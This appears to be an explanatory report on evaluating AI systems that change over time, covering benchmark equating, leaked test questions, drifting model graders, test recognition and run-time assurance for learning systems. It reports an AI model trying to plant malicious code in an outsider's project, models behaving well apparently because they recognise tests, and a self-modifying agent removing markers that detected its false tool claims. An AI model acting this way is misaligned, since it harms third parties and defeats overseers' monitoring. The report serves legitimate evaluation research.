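Votes on frozen models have already shown this kind of change in human judges. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes by people who compared answers from pairs of models and could declare both answers bad. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of 18 frozen models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Because the models had not changed, their apparent decline came from the evaluations. The researchers then estimated each month's shift for a given model using only pairs that did not include it. Subtracting that shift reduced the average rise to 0.19 points.

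A model hosted by a supplier would be a doubtful reference. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports that answers to identical requests drifted under one dated model name, although all the recorded technical details stayed constant. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a stored model can give different answers on other hardware or at a lower numerical precision. The assessor should therefore keep the software and settings as well as the weights.

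The reference model also has to suit the difficulty of the test. If a model gets only 2% of the questions right, its score can hardly fall when they become harder, so an assessor would need several reference models and would have to add stronger ones over time. An assessor also could not use a frozen model to detect that newer models saw the questions in training, because the frozen model's score would stay the same while theirs rose.

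### Linking two versions of an exam

Subtracting the reference model's loss assumes that a harder test lowers every system's score by the same number of points, which can't be true near 0% or 100%. Exam boards have to compare candidates who sat different versions of an exam, so they use a better method called equating. They put some of the same questions, called anchor questions, in both versions and use the answers to place the two versions on a common scale.

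Many boards use item response theory, which estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the chance of a right answer is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the candidate's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. For an AI test, the candidates are models.

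Only the difference θ − b affects the answers, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Suppose an assessor sets it at the average ability of the models tested that year. The models of 2026 are stronger than those of 2025, so zero stands for a higher ability in 2026, and the same question gets a lower difficulty. With invented figures for four shared questions:

| Anchor question | Difficulty, 2025 scale | Difficulty, 2026 scale | Difference |
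|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |

The questions are the same, so the assessor adds 0.8 to every 2026 figure to convert it to the 2025 scale. One system had an ability of 1.0 in 2025 and 0.5 in 2026. On the 2025 scale, its 2026 ability is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, so it has improved even though its unconverted figure fell. Its chance of answering question 3 has risen from 52% to 60%.

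Now suppose question 4 leaked, and most of the 2026 models learned the answer in training. The question looks very easy, so its 2026 difficulty falls from 0.6 to −2.6. This raises the difference for that question to 4.0 and the average difference to 1.6. The system's ability now converts to 2.1, so it appears to have gained 1.1 instead of 0.3. Every system tested in 2026 scores 0.8 too high, including those that never saw the question. A system that had really lost 0.5 would appear to have gained 0.3 and would keep its certificate.

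One leaked question is easy to find because its difference of 4.0 stands out. Without it, the average goes back to 0.8. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) does something similar with translated tests, using the most stable questions as anchors and then checking each remaining question for a shift in difficulty. An assessor could run the same check to compare results from different dates.

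If all four questions leaked, none would stand out, because their difficulties would fall together, just as they would if the models had become more able. Exam candidates tend to remember and pass on a few questions, but a benchmark is usually a single file, and a developer who collects it for training gets the whole set. International school surveys such as PISA keep their anchors secret between rounds. Secrecy is harder to maintain with a hosted model, because the assessor has to send the questions to the supplier's computers.

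### Item response theory in AI evaluation

Even a sound test gives uncertain results. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance that the institute published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on all the similar questions it might have contained. An assessor who writes new questions each year needs to estimate the second. With 200 new questions each time, the 95% margin of error on the fall from 84% to 79% would be about 7.6 points, so chance could explain the fall.

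NIST recommends considering generalised linear mixed models to estimate such uncertainty. Like item response theory, these models can estimate ability and difficulty together. In NIST's trial on 22 language models and three benchmarks, they gave narrower margins of error than simple averages but required more assumptions. The trial also showed that the difficulty labels expert question writers gave one set of science questions barely matched how difficult the questions were for the language models. An assessor therefore can't rely on experts to write a new version of a test that is as hard for AI as the old one.

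Separate tests can also share a scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They modelled each score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. To fix the scale, they set D = 0 and α = 1 for one benchmark, WinoGrande. Models that took several benchmarks provide the links, much as shared questions do in an exam, so the researchers left out any model with three or fewer scores. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, although few benchmarks are both easy enough for the first and hard enough for the second.

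Such a scale lets assessors replace a benchmark that has become too easy without losing the comparison with earlier years. However, Ho and colleagues think the scale overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which hardly any model does well yet. If one benchmark's questions have leaked and newer models have memorised them, the scale also overestimates those models' capability, though the other 37 benchmarks limit the error.

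A single number for ability can hide the change that matters to a particular customer. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that the usual formulas imply a model with higher ability has a better chance of answering each question correctly. But when Xu and Wu compared GPT versions, newer versions with better averages were reliably worse on some questions. The LSIRM paper's method adds a term for how well each model suits each question.

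Exam boards also have thousands of candidates from whom to estimate difficulty, while an AI assessor may have only a few dozen models, many of them closely related. This shortage may not always matter. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) used past runs of a changing AI agent to choose 200 questions that would predict its score on a full test. With 14 runs from a single day, the prediction was off by an average of 1.41 points, compared with 1.40 points with 287 runs from four weeks. But the agent hardly changed during the study, so the result provides little evidence about how well the method would work after a major update.

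Difficulty estimates also help assessors avoid wasting questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) selects questions to suit the ability of the model under test, as some computerised exams do for people. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) generates new questions when a model is too strong or too weak for the existing ones, and places them on the same scale.

### Questions that models saw in training

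SWE-bench Verified is an example of a good test that became less useful over time. It consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives the code and a description of a problem, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. OpenAI selected the problems with the help of software engineers in 2024, and AI developers then widely used the results to advertise new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting the results and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

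One reason was that some problems had been faulty from the start. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. For example, some hidden tests required details that were missing from the description, such as a particular function name. The flawed problems made up 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%.

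The other reason was leakage. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to find out what they had memorised. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the problem didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to the release notes in which that parameter appeared.

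The flawed tests lower the scores of capable models and the leaks raise them, both by unknown amounts. Equating can't repair the old results, because the benchmark's problems came from public code and none of them is a safe anchor. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of leakage.

Educational testers can protect future tests by keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST began a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers can't see. But outsiders can't look for flawed questions in a secret test, and finding those in SWE-bench Verified took several rounds of expert review. A secret test can also become less valid without any leak if a developer keeps using it to approve updates.

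### Graders that change

Examiners can become stricter or more lenient, so some exam boards mix scripts with agreed marks into each examiner's pile and step in if the examiner's marks differ too much from the agreed ones. The same check works for a language model that marks another model's answers.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. The grader marks one of them again at regular intervals while marking new answers from the system. A change in the system can't affect the old answers, so if their marks move, the grader has changed. Li runs two monitors based on the betting method described earlier, one for the new answers and one for the gap between the grader's marks and the human marks on the old answers. If the second monitor raises an alarm before the first or shortly after it, Li concludes that the grader drifted.

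In the main experiment, this method detected the replacement of one Gemini grader by another in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the system. When Li gave the grader stricter instructions, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new result, raised false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. But if the system and the grader change at about the same time, Li's method attributes the change only to the grader, so the team still has to recheck the system afterwards.

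Once a team knows that the grader has changed, it has to decide what to do with the scores. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three cases:

| What has changed | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Scores rise or fall, but the ranking stays the same | Convert the old scores to the new scale |
| Order | Some answers overtake others | Mark the old answers again |
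| Resolution | Nearly all answers get the same score | Don't use the new grader |

Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open models grade research proposals. The new Qwen version was mostly just more lenient. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. More than half of the proposals in the top 30% changed, and no conversion of scores could have restored the old ranking. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 gradings of a fixed set are enough to distinguish a change in leniency from a change that converting the scores can't correct. The set has to resemble the real work, because the new Gemma version seemed clearly stricter on specially constructed proposals but much less so on ordinary ones.

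Updating a grader does not always improve it. Of the five updates in *LLM Judges as Raters*, two brought the grader's marks closer to those of human markers, two moved them further away, and one had no clear effect. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found only one robust improvement among the steps they compared, from a very small model to a slightly larger one. But a grader that is never updated may cope badly with the answers of later models. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that graders retrained on newer answers marked those answers much better than the old graders did, and older answers almost as well. It seems sensible to update the grader occasionally and have the old and new versions mark the same answers at each changeover.

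### Models that recognise a test

A language model, unlike a reference weight, may behave differently because it is being measured. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see how often each would attack an outsider in this way (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

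Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Three later Anthropic models did so far less often: Opus 5 in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in 0%. But the later models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.

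Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had believed the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence, partly because Mythos 5 also called its target simulated in the July incident, when the target was a real person.

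Asking the model what it would do cannot replace observing what it does. In reconstructions of the incident, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet connection was real. Mythos 5 increasingly answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run they observed when they let it continue its task.

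Anchor questions and frozen models don't help when a new model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, since the questions stay equally difficult and the frozen models behave as they always have. Psychologists have a related problem with job applicants who give flattering answers about themselves in personality tests, and some questionnaires include questions meant to detect this. But a model that recognises the whole test may also recognise those questions.

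Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and to limit their pollution properly only during those tests. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust gases on ordinary roads, and the EU later added road tests to its approval procedure. AI developers could likewise compare a model's conduct in tests with records of its real work, for instance by counting how often it tries to get around a restriction. This is practical for common, minor misconduct, but the records may contain no relevant cases of rare and dangerous conduct, and an assessor can't give a model a real opportunity to attack a stranger as a test.

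## How do control engineers assess a system that learns while in use?

Retesting and frozen reference models both depend on a system staying the same long enough to be tested. A system that learns while in use may change after every case it handles, so the version an assessor tests may no longer exist a few days later.

Copies of the same product also become different from one another. Suppose 200 delivery robots leave the factory with identical software, and each one learns every night from the roads it crossed that day. After a month in different districts, the company has 200 different systems. If each robot crosses five roads a day, every version completes only five crossings before it changes. If all five succeed, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that the version's failure rate is below 45%.

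Control engineers have worked on this problem since the 1950s, because they wanted aircraft that could adjust their own controls in flight.

### Learned AI and learning AI

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI. Learned AI stays fixed in operation. Its maker may collect data in service and train an update, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. Learning AI keeps changing in operation, so nobody can qualify each version. The FAA concludes that assurance has to cover the learning itself, and that this may require new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification.

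A maker can often replace learning in use with regular, tested updates. The robot company could pool a week's crossings, train one new version, test it and install it on all 200 robots. The robots would adapt less to local conditions and improve a few days later, which seems acceptable for most commercial products. This approach is too slow when a system must adapt immediately, as when an aircraft has just lost part of its tail.

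The FAA gives learning AI a lower priority than learned AI. In 2024 it thought that agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, but it expected work on learning systems to remain at the "discovery" stage for more than three years. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts. SAE International and EUROCAE excluded online learning from their draft standard to limit risk. In the Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*, manufacturers describe current certification as largely suitable for learned AI but want new regulatory approaches for learning AI.

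Road vehicle regulators have taken a similar position. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) reports a preliminary consensus in a UN working group that vehicles should not learn in use. It adds that someone injured by a system that does so would struggle to prove that the defect existed when the system left the provider. The EU AI Act is more permissive about learning in use, as long as the provider determined the changes in advance.

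### What NASA learned from adaptive aircraft

One of NASA's three X-15 rocket planes had a control system that adjusted its own gain, which is how strongly the controls respond to an error. The system raised the gain until the aircraft began to tremble slightly, then lowered it a little. This worked on dozens of flights. On 15 November 1967 the aircraft went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the control system had begun to oscillate and kept its gain too high. The aircraft broke up and Adams died.

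In the 2000s NASA flew an F-15 with neural networks that adjusted the controls in flight. In one series of tests, engineers froze a tail surface to imitate damage. Learning generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch but also made it prone to rolling from side to side as the pilot tried to correct the roll. NASA later tried simpler controllers, with only a few adjustable numbers, on an F/A-18.

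A simplified example shows what engineers can prove about such controllers. Let *x* be the error in the aircraft's angle, and let θ be an unknown tendency, caused by damage, for that error to grow. The controller applies a correction *u* based on its estimate θ̂:

dx/dt = θx + u, where u = −(k + θ̂)x

dθ̂/dt = γx²

Here *k* is the fixed part of the gain and γ is the learning rate. Engineers then define a quantity that combines the flight error with the error in the estimate:

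V = x²/2 + (θ − θ̂)²/(2γ)

V changes at the rate dV/dt = −kx², so it can never rise. Neither error can therefore grow without limit, and *x* dies away. This argument is called a Lyapunov proof. It doesn't show that θ̂ reaches the true value, and it assumes that there are no gusts, delays or mistakes in the equations.

Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, describes what happens without those assumptions. In the example, x² is never negative, so θ̂ can only go up. Constant buffeting keeps pushing it higher even while the aircraft flies well, a problem known as parameter drift. If the controls respond 0.1 seconds late and θ is zero, the aircraft becomes unstable when the total gain k + θ̂ exceeds π/(2 × 0.1) ≈ 15.7. It could fly smoothly for an hour while θ̂ slowly rose, and then start to oscillate.

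Engineers commonly require an aircraft with an ordinary controller to stay stable even if the gain doubles. A standard Lyapunov proof for an adaptive controller gives no such safety margin, because it doesn't measure how close the system is to instability. Nguyen considers the lack of practical tools for measuring this perhaps one of the biggest barriers to adaptive control.

*Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) reported that five decades of research had led to no commercial use of truly adaptive flight control. Ten years later, Nguyen wrote that no such system had yet been certified for commercial airspace. Aircraft makers instead use gain scheduling, in which the controller looks up its settings in a table that engineers have fixed and tested for different speeds and altitudes.

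NASA also funded *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), which surveys adaptive and intelligent algorithms for civil aircraft and identifies the obstacles to certifying each kind. It found serious barriers, since developers are currently expected to specify and verify a system's correct behaviour completely before operation. More testing before the first flight can't remove that obstacle if the system will keep learning in use.

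### Taking control away in time

In run-time assurance, a monitor checks the system during operation and hands control to a simpler, trusted system when a limit is reached, so nobody has to prove that the learning goes well. In the Simplex architecture, the trusted system is a safe controller that engineers have verified. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend this architecture for robots and vehicles in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*.

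Suppose a warehouse truck learns to drive faster along its routes, and must never hit a wall. With invented figures, engineers could protect it like this:

1. They choose a fallback: full braking, which slows the truck by at least b = 2 m/s².
2. They establish the worst the learned controller could do before the brakes take effect. It can accelerate by at most a = 1 m/s², and the brakes respond within T = 0.5 seconds of the last check that the truck passed.
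3. They calculate the distance the truck needs at speed *v*, including a possible sensor error of ε = 0.2 metres:

   D = vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) + ε

4. The monitor measures speed and distance ten times a second. If the wall is closer than D, it applies the brakes.
5. After the truck has stopped, a worker checks the route before the learned controller takes over again.

At 3 m/s, the truck could travel 1.6 metres and reach 3.5 m/s before the brakes respond. It would then need another 3.1 metres to stop. Adding the sensor error makes D 4.9 metres. If the truck passes a check, it has room to continue until the next one and still stop, whatever the learned controller does in between. The proof does not depend on what the truck has learned, so it remains valid after every change.

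It does depend on the brakes and the sensors. If the floor is wet and the truck slows at only 1 m/s², it could hit the wall at about 2.5 m/s. The calculation also assumes the obstacle stands still. If a person might walk towards the truck at 1.5 m/s, D rises to 8.3 metres. In a busy aisle, the truck would then be braking most of the time.

The FAA wants researchers to answer three questions about run-time assurance: whether engineers designed the monitor's model correctly, how confident they can be in the backup, and why a backup that guarantees safety isn't the primary system. The last question is easy to answer for the truck, because its backup only brakes and so can't make deliveries. The backup is harder to design for an aircraft because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

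The US Air Force already uses this approach with human pilots. Since 2014 many of its F-16s have had a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, without anyone having had to predict what the pilot would do. It has saved at least ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness.

### Limiting what learning can change

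Engineers can also restrict the learning. In the flight example, they could set k = 2 and cap θ̂ at 6, so that the total gain never exceeds 8, about half the level at which the delay makes the aircraft unstable. The cap removes the danger from parameter drift, but if damage raises θ above 8, the controller is too weak to correct the error. Nguyen warns that such bounds also make an aircraft follow commands less accurately and may not keep it stable if its behaviour changes substantially.

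Any limit on learning has to apply to the total change since the assessment, not just to each step, because small steps add up, as in bio-creep. Suppose the engineers show that the truck's original steering keeps it at least 0.5 metres from the shelves, and that each degree of change in the steering brings it at most 0.1 metres closer. If learning can change the steering by 0.2 degrees a night, the truck could reach the shelves after 25 nights.

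The simplest way to enforce a total limit is to keep the original controller and add a learned correction, which the software caps at, say, 4 degrees in either direction. Limiting a neural network's weights is much less useful, because a small change in the weights can cause a large change in the output.

| Approach | What engineers can prove | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov proof | Errors stay limited while the system learns | The equations describe the system well, including delays and disturbances |
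| Run-time assurance | The system stays in the safe region, whatever it learns | The monitor detects danger in time, the fallback works, and the learner can't alter either |
| Limited correction | Behaviour stays within a set distance of the assessed version | The assessed version had enough margin, and conditions still match the assessment |

None of these proofs shows that the system's performance improves, and Nguyen writes that "incorrect learning is worse than no learning at all".

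### Forgetting

A system can also get worse at old tasks by learning new ones. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe this as catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning interferes with or erases what a model learned earlier. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to other numbers, then to add two. It soon lost most of what it had learned about adding one. A delivery robot that keeps learning through a dry summer might likewise lose its ability to cross wet roads, and nobody would notice until the roads were wet again in autumn.

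Developers can mix old examples with the new ones, or protect the weights that matter most to old tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, which researchers at DeepMind proposed in 2017, does the second by training the network to minimise

L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)².

L_new is the error on the new task, wᵢ* is the old value of each weight, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on that weight. A larger λ keeps the weights closer to their old values. The penalty sets no fixed limit on how far the weights can move, so enough new data can still override it.

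An assessor can test for forgetting more easily than for most effects of learning, because the old tasks are known. The company could rerun the wet-road tests after each night's learning and restore the previous night's weights if the robot fails. A run-time monitor also provides some evidence. If the truck's automatic brakes used to engage twice a week and now engage twice a day, the truck has probably learned something wrong, even if it has never hit anything.

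### Agents that change through their notes

Many agents built on language models store notes about earlier tasks or rewrite their own instructions. The model's weights and version number stay the same, so a monitor that queries the model directly would detect no change. But the agent's answer depends on the notes as well as the request, so the agent is learning AI under the FAA's definition, even though its model is learned AI.

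*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong et al., 2025) found that when a new task resembled a stored one, agents tended to produce a similar output. Mistakes in the stored record could therefore spread to later tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that agents could become less safe as they accumulated memories. In one example, a customer-service agent learns that refunds have earned good ratings and starts offering them to customers who haven't asked.

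The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia published in 2025, rewrites its own program while the underlying language model stays fixed. Its score on a set of programming tasks rose from 20% to 50%. In another experiment, the researchers wanted it to stop making false claims about using its tools, but one version removed the markers they used to detect those claims. Run-time assurance assumes that a learner can't alter its own monitor in this way.

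Notes have an advantage over weights because people can read them. A company can store each day's notes, compare them with last week's and delete a bad entry. An assessor can copy the agent, stop the copy from writing new notes, and run the same tests with and without the existing ones. However, limiting the length of the notes doesn't limit their effect, because a single line such as "customers who complain should get a refund" could change hundreds of decisions. Notes therefore have no equivalent of the 4-degree limit on steering.

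### Which AI systems can engineers protect this way?

Run-time assurance needs a definable safe region and a safe fallback. A drone can stay inside a mapped area and land if it reaches the edge. An automated insulin pump can return to a preset rate, which is safe for most patients for a while.

In 2018 Google let a learned system control the cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes the system chose new settings, and separate software on site checked them against the operators' limits. The data centre could return to its ordinary rules if necessary. Google reported that energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% over several months as the system gathered more data.

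A general assistant has no definable safe region and no safe fallback. Nobody can write a formula that separates harmful from helpful advice on every subject. If a monitor flags an answer as possibly bad, it could make the assistant refuse, but refusing may be dangerous if the user has just described the symptoms of a heart attack. Passing the question to an older model doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody has verified that model's answers.

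Engineers can still limit what an assistant does, even if they can't define what it should say. Zheng and colleagues recommend a similar division for machines, in which language models and other large general-purpose models assist, and independent software checks their outputs wherever someone can specify what is correct. For the customer-service agent, the company's payment server could refuse any refund above €50 and any that would take the day's total above €2,000. Whatever the agent writes in its notes, the company then can't lose more than €2,000 a day through refunds, provided that every refund goes through the server and the agent can't change the limits. These limits don't stop the agent from giving customers false information about their rights.

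Stopping an agent isn't always safe either. If the monitor interrupts an agent halfway through moving a company's files to a new server, the agent may already have deleted files that it hasn't copied. The company could require the agent to copy everything first, check the copies and only then delete the originals. The monitor could then stop the agent at any point without causing any files to be lost.
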